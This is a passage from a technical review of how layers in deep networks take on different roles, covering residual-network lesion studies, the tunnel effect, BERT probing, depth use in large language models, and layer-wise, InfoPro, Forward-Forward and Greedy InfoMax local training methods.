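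*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) drew attention to experiments in which Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie damaged trained networks. Removing a single layer from a 15-layer VGG network raised its error on CIFAR-10 to around 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. This was expected, because each layer in a VGG network receives input only from the one before it. In a ResNet, removing a block usually caused only a small loss of accuracy, and shuffling the blocks of a 110-layer ResNet raised its error gradually. If each block computed new features that the next one needed, both changes should have ruined the network's accuracy.

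Greff and colleagues proposed that successive blocks repeatedly improve an estimate of the same features. A ResNet consists of several stages, and within a stage the activations keep the same dimensions. The first block of a stage makes a rough estimate and the others refine it. If $A_i$ is the value towards which feature $i$ is converging, every estimate should be right on average:

$$\mathbb E[a_i^k-A_i]=0$$

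Subtracting this equation for block $k-1$ from the one for block $k$ gives $\mathbb E[F_i^k]=0$. Each block should therefore correct individual examples without shifting the average. In a trained ResNet-50, measured on 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage fitted less well. The shrinking spread is modest evidence. $A_i$ can't be observed, so any test needs a stand-in such as the stage's last output, and the distance to that output tends to shrink as blocks are added even if their updates are unrelated.

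On this view, new levels of abstraction appear between stages rather than between layers. Alain and Bengio's figures for ResNet-50 only partly support this. Blocks within stages accounted for 53 percentage points of the fall in probe error, and the three transitions between stages for only 10. Refining an estimate can evidently make classes much easier to separate. Residual networks therefore weaken the case for compositional dependence between neighbouring blocks, but not the case for progressive separability.

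### The tunnel effect

Progressive separability also has limits. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues trained image classifiers with far more capacity than their tasks required and attached a linear probe to every layer. They recorded the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
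|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | Layer 4 | – |
| VGG, 19 layers | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining ones the tunnel. In the tunnel, separability hardly improves, but the activations come to vary appreciably in fewer directions. In the VGG and fully connected networks, the number of these directions falls to roughly the number of classes. Activations for examples of the same class move closer together, and the classes move farther apart. The extractor makes the classes separable and the tunnel compresses the result, which is a clear case of layer-role differentiation.

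Compression removes information that other tasks could use. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, the probes performed best on the last layer before the tunnel. The tunnel still matters for the original task, since resetting its weights to their starting values reduced accuracy considerably.

The tunnel's length depends on the network's spare capacity. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel, while training on more classes shortened it. A network with a hard enough task may have no tunnel. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, which distinguishes 1,000 classes, the last block raised probe accuracy from 61% to 69%, so even the block before it fell short of the 95% mark.

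### Does BERT follow the classical pipeline?

The best-known claim of an ordered hierarchy in a language model concerns BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. Older language software ran as a pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs in which each used the output of the one before. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used probes to find where BERT held the information for each step. The steps appeared in the traditional order: parts of speech, sentence structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

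Tenney and colleagues found that the order held on average, but that for individual sentences BERT could use higher-level information to revise a low-level decision, such as a word's part of speech. A strict pipeline couldn't do this, because information in it flows only from lower levels to higher ones. Later accounts often omit this qualification.

The average order is fragile too. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) shows that it depends on how much of the sentence each test example requires. Coreference often links distant words, whereas nearby words are usually enough to determine a part of speech, so a task may appear late because its examples are long. Changing the mix of lengths can produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks. In 2022 Jingcheng Niu, Wei Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the original probes and found no conclusive support for a separation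 by layer.

Another problem is that the pipeline hypothesis infers the order of processing from the accuracy of probes, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A probe can show that syntax becomes readable before coreference, but not that BERT computes coreference from syntax. At most, then, the BERT results extend progressive separability to several properties that become readable at different depths, and are not evidence of compositional dependence. Despite this dispute, *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) still describes the progression from surface patterns through syntax to meaning as a widely held intuition.

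### How large language models use their depth

BERT and today's large language models are transformers, which are also residual networks. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Researchers can therefore ask whether a transformer's later layers build on earlier ones or refine the same estimate, as Greff and colleagues asked about ResNets.

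Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with school mathematics problems. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

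Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the residual stream at the same point when an earlier layer is skipped. A value near zero means layer $l$ does nearly the same thing with or without the earlier layer.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on later layers. Skipping one in the second half had small effects on later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens, although it still changed the prediction for the current token. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the first half gathers information, with layers that may build on one another, while layers in the second half adjust the predicted probabilities largely independently of one another. There is thus some evidence of compositional dependence in the first half and little in the second, though the two halves do have different roles.

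A model that solves problems by composing intermediate results should use its later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase for harder mathematics questions or questions that required more steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one, as if the larger model spread similar processing over more layers.

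*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports underused depth across model sizes, kinds of training and levels of difficulty. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of protein sequences. In a model with 15 billion parameters, many layers in the second half could be skipped with little effect on the layers after them.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, considered three explanations for why extra layers still help: layers might build increasingly abstract features, take small steps along a smooth path, or act like an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the middle layers changed the residual stream by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models of the same family, each change was smaller. These findings fit poorly with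 the first explanation, since a network building increasingly abstract features should finish early with simple inputs and use its extra layers for features that shallower networks lack. Consecutive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which fits poorly with a smooth path.

That leaves the ensemble, which predicts how the loss depends on depth. If $\ell$ layers make independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2/\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should be proportional to $1/\ell$. Liu and colleagues fitted a power of depth to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and found an exponent of $1.2\pm0.3$, which agrees with the predicted value of 1. Smooth paths can produce the same exponent, so the fit alone can't distinguish the two. The first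 and last layers behaved differently from the middle ones and may well compute distinct features. Similar layers aren't interchangeable either. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, a model that applied one block repeatedly reached a loss of about 7.6, compared with 4.2 for a standard transformer.

The case against composition has weaknesses. Most of these measurements average over many tokens and reflect the size of an update more than its content. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, approximated each layer with a simple map that treats every token separately. The map captured the main direction of the update, but replacing the layer with it changed the model's output most where the approximation was worst. The rank correlation between the approximation error and the change in output was above 0.6 in six of seven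 models. Some correlation is to be expected, since a worse replacement disturbs the network more, but the result suggests that the important part of a layer's update may be small.

Skipping layers can also mislead, because later layers sometimes compensate for the missing one, as *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) points out in a study of models for tabular data. A test that measures only the output, like the ResNet lesions, can then underestimate how much the network normally relies on the missing layer. The measure used by Csordás and colleagues is less affected, because a layer that compensates changes its own contribution.

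The best evidence for composition comes from a task with a known number of steps. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories that state a chain of two to ten family relations and asked how the first person is related to the last, which always has a single-token answer. At each layer, they applied the model's output layer directly to the residual stream to see which answer it would produce at that point. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In several of the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. The effect was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task, especially when the fine-tuning did not preserve their general language ability. Large models can therefore use depth to combine results, at least on this task,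 even if they rarely seem to do so on average.

In these models too, separability doesn't always increase all the way to the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use a model's activations as a summary of a text, and found that middle layers often did better than the last. A language model's last layers prepare its prediction of the next token, and a representation suited to that may be less useful for other tasks, much as in the tunnel.

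How a model uses its depth also depends on its design and training. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) examines LLaDA, which generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's redundant layers are mostly in the first 40–60% of the network, the opposite of the pattern in Llama. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that later layers do more indispensable work in models that gain layers during training or pass repeatedly through the same ones. Csordás and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used later layers for later steps of a calculation, most clearly in a design that shares weights between layers. All these models learned by backpropagation, so their differences must come from their architecture or other parts of their training.

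## From 2018: local losses that use the labels

Supervised layer-wise training gave poor results when Bengio and colleagues tried it on MNIST. Around 2018 several groups tried it again, with convolutional layers and rectifiers and without end-to-end fine-tuning. Their experiments could change the learning rule while keeping the architecture the same, which the studies of ImageNet classifiers and language models could not do. The results conflict. In some locally trained networks the classes become easier to separate at every layer, while in others nearly all the improvement comes in the first few layers.

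### One head per layer

Belilovsky and colleagues built image classifiers by the same greedy procedure as deep belief networks, but with labels. They trained each new convolutional layer, with weights $\theta_j$, together with an auxiliary head, with weights $\gamma_j$, to classify the images. They then discarded the head, except for the last one, which makes the finished network's predictions. If $x_j$ is the output of the frozen layers below, $\rho$ the rectifier and $C$ the head,

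$$x_{j+1}=\rho\,W_{\theta_j}P_jx_j,\qquad (\theta_j,\gamma_j)=\arg\min_{\theta,\gamma}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\ell\big(C_\gamma(x_{j+1}^n),\,y^n\big)$$

At some layers, $P_j$ halves the image's resolution by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels, and at the others it does nothing. Belilovsky and colleagues chose this reversible operation over pooling because pooling discards information.

The simplest head averages the activations over each quarter of the image and applies a linear classifier. Larger heads put one or two convolutional layers in front of the classifier. The gradient reaches $\theta_j$ through these extra layers, so the new layer learns features that a small network can use, even if a linear classifier can't use them yet.

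Adding a layer need not increase the training loss. The new layer could copy its input, since rectified activations are never negative and a second rectification leaves them unchanged. With the previous head, it would then reach the previous loss. This assumes that width and resolution stay the same. The argument holds even if later layers add nothing, so experiments are needed to show whether they help.

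On ImageNet they did. In a network of eight layers with linear heads, the correct class was among the top five predictions for about 23% of images after the first layer and about 80% after the last, and the rise was nearly a straight line over the first five layers. Larger heads produced better networks, as the accuracy of each network's top prediction shows:

| Auxiliary head | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
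|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.3% | 58.1% |
| One convolutional layer, then linear | 90.4% | 65.7% |
| Two convolutional layers, then linear | 91.7% | 69.7% |

The networks with larger heads also had narrower layers and used batch normalisation, and the last head added depth to the finished network. A comparison on VGG-11 removes the difference in depth, because both versions had the same final architecture. Layer-wise training with the largest heads reached 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 67.9% for end-to-end training.

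Belilovsky and colleagues also trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to each layer. Linear separability rose at every layer with all three heads, although only the linear head trains for it directly. Heads with more layers gave a slower early rise but a higher final level. When they used small convolutional networks as probes instead, accuracy also improved with depth, and much more so in the networks with larger heads. A layer can evidently be a good input for further layers before a linear classifier can use it well.

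### Information lost in the first modules

Wang, Ni and colleagues obtained much worse results from local training in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021). They divided the 32 layers of a ResNet-32 into $K$ modules of equal depth. Each module had a head that averaged every channel over the whole image and applied a linear classifier. Backpropagation ran only within each module, so $K=1$ is end-to-end training, and with $K=16$ a gradient crosses only about two layers.

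| Modules | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test error | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |

In the locally trained networks, linear probe error dropped sharply in the first module or first few modules, to well below that of the end-to-end network at the same depth, and then hardly changed. In the end-to-end network, the error fell throughout the network, with the largest drop in the later layers.

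To find out why better early features led to a worse network, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information the activations $h$ at each depth contain about the input $x$ and the label $y$. They estimated the mutual information with the input, $I(h,x)$, by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from $h$. They estimated the mutual information with the label, $I(h,y)$, by training a new convolutional network to classify the image from $h$ and using its accuracy.

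In the end-to-end network, information about the label stayed level from the first layer to the last, while information about the input declined gradually as the network discarded details that didn't matter for the task. In the locally trained networks, both fell steeply within the first few modules. These measurements showed the information collapse that Bengio and colleagues had guessed at.

A decoder or classifier of a fixed size can miss information that is in a more complicated form, so a lower estimate may mean that the information is still there but harder to extract. The later modules are also small, so they could be unable to use it either.

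### The InfoPro loss

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train each module to pass on as much of its input as possible while removing what is irrelevant to the label. They call a variable $r$ a nuisance if it affects the image but is independent of the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. Let $r^*$ be the nuisance about which the activations reveal the most. The information propagation loss, or InfoPro loss, is

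$$\mathcal L_{\text{InfoPro}}(h)=\alpha\big[-I(h,x)+\beta\,I(r^*,h)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights chosen in advance. Finding $r^*$ would mean separating out everything irrelevant in the image, so Wang and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. Because the nuisance and the label are independent, what the activations reveal about each cannot add up to more than what they reveal about the image:

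$$I(h,y)+I(h,r^*)\le I(h,x)$$

Replacing $I(r^*,h)$ in the loss with $I(h,x)-I(h,y)$, which is at least as large, gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{InfoPro}}\le-\lambda_1I(h,x)-\lambda_2I(h,y),\qquad \lambda_1=\alpha(1-\beta),\quad \lambda_2=\alpha\beta$$

In practice, every module except the last trains on a reconstruction loss with weight $\lambda_1$ and a classification loss with weight $\lambda_2$. A contrastive loss can replace the classification loss. It pulls together the activations of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes.

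The experiments also included decoupled greedy learning, a later method from Belilovsky and colleagues. It uses the same convolutional head as InfoPro but no decoder, which makes it possible to see how much each part contributes. These are the CIFAR-10 errors for ResNet-32:

| Local training | 2 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 10.30% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Convolutional head | 8.69% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
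| InfoPro, classification loss | 8.13% | 11.40% | 14.23% |
| InfoPro, contrastive loss | 7.76% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

With 16 modules, the larger head lowers the error by 8.4 percentage points, the decoder by another 2.0 and the contrastive loss by another 1.5. The best result is still 5.4 points worse than end-to-end training. Using the extra computation in the main network helps much less. For a ResNet-110 split into 16 modules, a deeper network with linear heads lowers the error from 18.92% to 17.35%, whereas convolutional heads lower it to 13.80%.

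With two modules, InfoPro slightly outperformed end-to-end training on ImageNet (21.85% error against 22.03% for a ResNet-101). Training this way saves memory, but the result is weak evidence about layers that learn alone, because backpropagation still assigned credit within each half of the network.

The best values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depended on depth. In a four-module network, the first module did better with little weight on classification and the third with more. By choosing the weights this way, Wang and colleagues in effect trained the early modules to keep information and the later ones to classify.

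### Why locally trained layers do the same job

Sakamoto and Sato found that a bigger architecture improves layer-wise networks much less than it improves end-to-end networks. This table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with the cross-entropy loss.

| Network | End-to-end | Layer-wise, linear head | Layer-wise, two-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
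| ResNet18 | 93.9% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

Switching from VGG11 to ResNet50 added 3.2 points with end-to-end training and 0.6 with layer-wise training and linear heads. Probes on ResNet50 showed the same early jump and long plateau that Wang and colleagues had seen.

The plateau could mean that the upper layers lacked useful input, or that their local losses kept them from using it. To find out which, Sakamoto and Sato kept the layers up to the start of the plateau and retrained the rest end to end. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for a network trained end to end throughout. They concluded that the early layers had already lost information needed for classification. That is reasonable, but Yosinski and colleagues found that upper layers can fail to relearn a good solution even on frozen layers that once supported it. Some of the remaining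 four-point gap may therefore reflect information that was present but hard to use.

A two-dimensional example shows how a linear head can cause the loss. Class $+1$ lies near a circle of radius 3, mostly to the right of the centre, and class $-1$ near a circle of radius 1, mostly to the left. Distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly, but calculating it requires both coordinates and a nonlinear function. The first layer computes $z=Wx$, where $W$ is a 2 × 2 matrix, and its head predicts the class from the sign of $v^{\top}z$, where $v$ has length 1. The local loss is

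$$\mathcal L=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\!\big(1+e^{-2y_iv^{\top}Wx_i}\big)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The last term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The gradient for $W$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W}=-v\,g^{\top}+2\lambda W,\qquad g=\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,y_i\,x_i$$

where $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for examples that the head classifies badly. When training settles, the gradient is zero, so

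$$W=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,v\,g^{\top}$$

A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, so $Wx$ is a multiple of $v$ for every input $x$, and the layer maps the plane onto a line. The examples change $W$ only along $v$, and weight decay shrinks everything else to zero. Each class is symmetric about the horizontal axis, so $g$ points along that axis and only the horizontal coordinate remains.

The points $(0.5,\,2.96)$, from the outer circle, and $(0.5,\,0.87)$, from the inner one, have the same activation after the first layer, so no later layer can separate them. With a loss at the output of a deeper network, the gradient would have preserved the vertical coordinate, because it would have helped to calculate the distance from the origin.

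The example omits the nonlinearity of real layers, and the collapse depends on weight decay. But the calculation extends to more classes. A linear layer with a ten-output linear head would keep at most ten directions, about as many as Masarczyk and colleagues found at the end of networks trained on ten classes. Layer-wise training can thus make the first layer do the compression that happens in the tunnel of an end-to-end network.

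Something similar seems to happen in small real networks. In LeNet5, a five-layer network, layer-wise training on CIFAR-10 raised the first layer's dependence on both input and label, measured by HSIC, and then lowered it. A two-layer head removed the decline. On MNIST, where a greedy solution is good enough, the two kinds of training gave similar curves.

In ResNet18, both end-to-end and layer-wise training lowered the middle layers' dependence on the input and the label. In the layers near the output, end-to-end training kept dependence on the label high while slightly reducing dependence on the input, whereas layer-wise training reduced both, as it had in the middle. Sakamoto and Sato conclude from this that end-to-end training gives layers different roles and layer-wise training doesn't. Under layer-wise training, each layer minimises the same loss as the layers that produce its input.

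When Sakamoto and Sato added a term to each local loss that rewarded dependence on the input, every layer became more dependent on both the input and the label, but accuracy fell. A layer can keep all the information in its input by copying it, without learning anything. InfoPro did improve accuracy, perhaps because its balance between keeping information and classifying could change with depth.

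These comparisons gave every layer the same kind of target, so the uniform roles may come from the targets. *FFR* (2026), a local method for predicting numbers such as the quality of a photograph, supports this explanation. It reports that when every layer had to predict the number directly, the hidden layers followed almost the same learning curve, like copies of one predictor. The method instead divides the targets for successive blocks into 16, 32, 64 and 64 intervals. Early layers then quickly learned rough predictions, which deeper layers kept refining. Local training can therefore produce layers with different roles, but here the designer chose the roles in advance.

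### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton's *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) proposed a local method that needs no trainable head. It replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on positive data and one on negative data. For MNIST, Hinton wrote a label into the first ten pixels of each image, using the right label for positive examples and a wrong one for negative examples. Because the two differ only in the label, features unrelated to it don't help distinguish them.

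Each layer learns to make its activities large for positive examples and small for negative ones. Its goodness is the sum of the squared activities $a_j$, and the probability it assigns to an example being positive is

$$p(\text{positive})=\sigma\Big(\sum_j a_j^2-\theta\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\theta$ is a threshold. To classify a test image, one runs it through the network with each of the ten labels in turn, adds up the goodness of all layers except the first, and picks the label with the highest total.

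If a layer passed on its activities unchanged, the next layer could distinguish positive from negative examples by the size of the activities alone and would have nothing new to learn. Hinton therefore divides the activities by their overall length before passing them on, so the next layer has to find some other difference. Suppose a layer with two units responds with $(3,4)$ to a positive example and $(0.3,0.4)$ to a negative one. The goodness is 25 for the first and 0.25 for the second, but the next layer receives $(0.6,0.8)$ both times.

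This normalisation removes the size of the response, but its direction can still reveal whether the example was positive or negative. If the layer responds with $(5,0)$ to positive examples and $(0,1)$ to negative ones, the next layer receives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which it can distinguish just as easily as the original responses. Whether deeper layers learn anything new therefore depends on how earlier layers represent the two kinds of data.

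On MNIST, a Forward-Forward network with four hidden layers had 1.36% test error, about the same as the 1.4% that Hinton gives as typical for backpropagation without special regularisation. On CIFAR-10, Forward-Forward had 41% error with either two or three hidden layers, while backpropagation had 37% with two and 39% with three. Since the third layer didn't help backpropagation either, these experiments could not show whether Forward-Forward makes good use of depth.

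Hinton acknowledged that later layers cannot affect what earlier ones learn, which he called an apparent "major weakness" compared with backpropagation. He addressed this with a recurrent network that is given the same image for several time steps. Each layer receives the normalised activities of the layers above and below it from the previous step, so information from higher layers can influence lower ones without a backward pass. The CIFAR-10 networks worked this way. On MNIST, the recurrent version had 1.31% error, barely better than the ordinary one.

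*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) treats Forward-Forward's goodness as the output of an auxiliary head with fixed weights. It concludes that the method in effect fits a series of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than a single deep network.

### What deeper Forward-Forward layers add

Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, trained networks of 2 to 32 layers on MNIST, repeating each design with 30 random starting points. Deeper layers took longer to reach 70% accuracy at telling positive from negative examples. A layer's delay depended on its depth but not on how many layers came after it, as expected when later layers send no signal back. The accuracy of the whole network followed that of its shallow layers most closely. Training stopped after 30 passes through the data, and some deep layers may have needed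 longer, so this result alone doesn't show that they are useless.

The problem is clearer in convolutional networks. Sakamoto and Sato found that the original algorithm performed at chance on CIFAR-10, probably because convolutions weaken a label written into a few pixels. When they represented each label by a whole image and supplied it directly to the layer being trained, accuracy rose to 48.7%, but it still fell as they added more layers. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (2025) also reports that accuracy declines from layer to layer in standard Forward-Forward networks.

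A Forward-Forward layer learns nothing from the layers above it, so the first three layers are the same whether the network has three layers or seven. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) measures the contribution of deeper layers by comparing a probe on these three layers with a probe on the whole network. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, two plain versions of the objective lost 3.66 and 6.17 points with five layers, and 7.14 and 9.12 points with seven. A third objective lost only 0.51 points with five layers and 1.46 with seven. On CIFAR-10, one of the plain versions lost 1.55 points with seven layers. On MNIST, the added layers helped all three objectives by 6 to 9 points.

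So deeper layers are useful in some cases, depending on both the data and the objective. Architecture can also confound comparisons of depth. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) found that VGG11 did worse than the shallower VGG8, by 6.97 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.49 on CIFAR-100, but VGG11's early layers were also half as wide.

Other objectives can reverse the decline. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* calculates goodness separately for different parts of the image. With this change, accuracy improved from layer 2 to layer 7 of a VGG8, though the gains shrank with depth. *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* (2025) replaces goodness with a comparison between examples. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing, the Fisher score rose from 2.97 to 9.81 across four independently trained layers. This score compares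 the spread between classes with the spread within them, so it can rise without any new features if each class becomes more compact.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim about feature hierarchies, that features become more abstract with depth. They trained three Forward-Forward layers and examined the images that most strongly activated individual units. A unit in the first layer responded to eggnog, one in the second to things that fasten or link, such as chains and padlocks, and one in the third to water in the background. But the layers took their input from CLIP, a large image model trained end to end, which had already learned a great deal about objects and scenes. Tang and colleagues also supported the ordering with selected examples and did not measure abstraction.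 They scored 430 units on how well a short description fitted the images that activated them, and the average of 0.83 out of 1 is evidence that the selected units were interpretable, but not that abstraction increased with depth.

### Making the layers cooperate

The opposite problem to isolation can also occur, when a layer knows too much about what earlier ones have achieved. In some versions of Forward-Forward, a block's loss includes the goodness already accumulated below it. Yousefiramandi (2026), in *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, showed that later blocks then have little reason to learn. Let $m$ be the margin by which a block scores the correct label above a wrong one, and let $P$ be the total margin of the earlier blocks. The block's loss is

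$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta(m+\gamma P)}\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the earlier margin counts and $\beta$ how sharply the loss falls. Compared with a block that ignores the earlier ones ($\gamma=0$), the gradient shrinks by the factor

$$R=\frac{1+e^{\beta m}}{1+e^{\beta(m+\gamma P)}}$$

With $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.7$, $m=0$ and $P=2$, $R$ is about 0.007, so the block receives less than 1% of the signal. In a trained four-block network, the average reduction was between 93% and 96% in every block after the first.

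Setting $\gamma$ to zero restored the signal. This and similar repairs raised the margins of deeper blocks up to fivefold on CIFAR-100 and up to 45-fold in an eight-block network on CIFAR-10, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This is partly because the network predicts from the sum of all the blocks' scores, which doesn't depend on which block supplies the margin. Yousefiramandi redistributed the scores of a CIFAR-100 network so that the last block's share rose from 14% to 98%, and none of 10,000 predictions changed. A block can therefore separate the classes well by itself without adding anything that the earlier blocks lacked. The repairs did change what the networks learned, since the retrained networks' predictions differed from one another on 13–26% of CIFAR-100 test images.

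Beigzad (2025), in *NetworkFF*, tried to make layers cooperate by adding the goodness $G_k$ of the other layers to each layer's own:

$$G_l^{\text{collab}}=G_l+\gamma_l\sum_{k\ne l}\alpha_{lk}G_k$$

With learned values of $\gamma_l$, MNIST accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.8% and Fashion-MNIST accuracy from 81.0% to 83.0%. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the 92.0% baseline was far below Hinton's own MNIST result, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep hierarchies. The formula also resembles the accumulated goodness that causes free-riding. If the other layers already have high goodness for positive examples, training pushes layer $l$ less strongly to raise its own.

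Training several layers as a unit has produced larger gains. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Ortiz Torres, Lange and Raulf, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Blocks can overlap, so that the last layer of one is also the first layer of the next, or they can be separate. The paper's version used separate blocks, alternated the updates between iterations and assigned groups of channels to particular classes. CIFAR-10 error fell to about 18%, compared with 48% for the paper's convolutional network with the original algorithm. Grouping channels alone reduced it to 27%, so training layers together accounts for at most part of the improvement. Any gain from training them together comes from restoring credit assignment over a short distance.

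### Does the head's capacity decide?

An auxiliary head takes the place of the layers that will later sit above the one being trained. If the head is linear, features that need further processing don't lower the loss, and the layer may discard them. In the multiplication network described earlier, an extreme case, the first block could learn nothing from a linear head. A larger head can do some of the further processing during training, so those features can lower the loss. The capacity of the head might therefore explain why some layer-wise networks form a hierarchy and others don't.

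Several results are consistent with this. In Belilovsky and colleagues' networks, larger heads slowed the early rise in separability and increased its final level. In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-32 with 16 modules, larger heads cut the error by about a third. Forward-Forward has no trainable head, and the deep layers in its plain versions often add little or make performance worse.

But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Belilovsky and colleagues' ImageNet network improved from layer to layer with linear heads. The conflict with the later studies is smaller than it looks, since Belilovsky and colleagues' linear-head networks also improved quickly and then levelled off on CIFAR-10. Those networks had five layers, so the plateau took up little of the curve, whereas ResNet-32 and ResNet50 have dozens of layers over which a plateau can appear. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, which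 leaves much more for a second or third layer to do.

Other differences between the experiments could matter as much. Belilovsky and colleagues' linear-head ImageNet network started with 256 channels, while a standard ResNet-32 starts with 16, and a wide layer can carry more information that its own head doesn't use. Their reversible downsampling also preserved that information. No experiment has varied head, width, depth and task separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

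The kind of head matters too. With the cross-entropy loss, a two-layer head improved Sakamoto and Sato's ResNets by at most 0.6 points and made VGG11 worse. With a contrastive loss, the same change raised ResNet50 from 88.7% to 92.0%. A convolutional head can combine features from neighbouring positions before averaging over the image, as the network's later layers do. Sakamoto and Sato suggested that the remaining gap may be partly due to the lack of convolutions in their heads.

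Wang and colleagues found that convolutional heads did not prevent information collapse. In networks trained with these heads but without a decoder, information about the label still dropped sharply in the early modules. A larger head gives a layer no information about what the real layers above it will need, so it can't adapt the layer's features to them as end-to-end training does. Larger heads also don't differentiate the layers' roles when every layer has the same loss. *FFR* and InfoPro gave layers different roles by changing the losses.

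The ImageNet network with linear heads again provides the most informative result on compositional dependence. Its last layer and head together form a network with one hidden layer. A network of that kind reached only 12.3% accuracy when applied directly to images, but 58.1% when applied to the output of seven trained layers. Random layers would probably not have produced this gain, since a convolutional network with random weights reached 12.9% in the same comparison, although its architecture may have been different. The last layer was therefore almost certainly using features that earlier layers had learned, even though those layers had received no signal about how it would use them.

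## From 2019: local learning without labels, and comparisons with the visual cortex

A layer trained only to predict the class can discard all other information about the image without increasing its local loss, which easily leads to information collapse. With ten equally common classes, the label carries only $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits per image. Training without labels can use a harder task, such as identifying which of many patches came from the same photograph, and a layer has to keep more of its input to do well at it. Since 2019, several groups have trained modern architectures this way, and some researchers have compared locally trained layers with areas of the visual cortex.

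### Greedy InfoMax

Neighbouring parts of a natural signal have a lot in common. Two nearby patches of a photograph often show the same object in the same light, and two nearby fragments of speech usually come from the same speaker. In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) used this regularity to train networks with one loss per module and no gradient passing between modules. They called the method Greedy InfoMax.

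Module $m$ turns the patch at position $t$ into a vector $z_t^m$. From this vector it has to identify the patch $k$ steps further on, within a set $X$ that also contains random patches:

$$s_j=\exp\!\big((z_j^m)^{\top}W_k^m z_t^m\big),\qquad \ell_k=-\log\frac{s_{t+k}}{\sum_{j\in X}s_j}$$

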